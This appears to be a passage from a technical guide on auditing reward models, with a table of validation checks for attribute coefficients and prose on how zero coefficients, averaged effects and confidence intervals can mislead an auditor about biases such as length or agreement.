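| Refitting | Same sign each time | Similar size each time | Similar ratio each time | Near zero each time |
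| Planted coefficients | Recovers the sign | Recovers the size | Recovers the ratio | Detects small effects |
| Single-attribute edits | Reward moves in the stated direction | Change matches the coefficient | Edits to both attributes give the stated ratio | Negligible change on every type of prompt |
| Trained model's responses | Direction still holds | Size still holds | Ratio still holds | Change still negligible |

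A claim about preference data rather than a reward model requires edited responses that annotators have compared, because a model's score can't show what people would have chosen. The last row isn't necessary for such a claim.

Claiming that the reward model ignores an attribute requires the strictest tests, because an attribute with a coefficient of zero can still have a large effect. The whole effect may come from the neural network. For example, if agreement had a coefficient of 0 but editing a response to add agreement still raised its reward by 0.6, the model would reward agreement. The attribute may also change the effects of other attributes, or raise the rival response's utility through a cross-effect.

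Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. The correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses to one set of prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest models favoured shorter answers, three with a stronger correlation than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. An auditor who looked only at the overall figure would have reported that length hardly mattered.

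Edits can put a bound on the size of an effect, but they can't prove that it is exactly zero. Suppose edits to the user's stated nationality change the reward by 0.02 on average, with a standard error of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.12. The auditor can report that the average effect is probably at most about an eighth of the effect of one unit of accuracy, and should then check each type of prompt separately.

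In ResLogit, a coefficient of exactly zero for every option rules out an effect, but only because of what the network receives as input.
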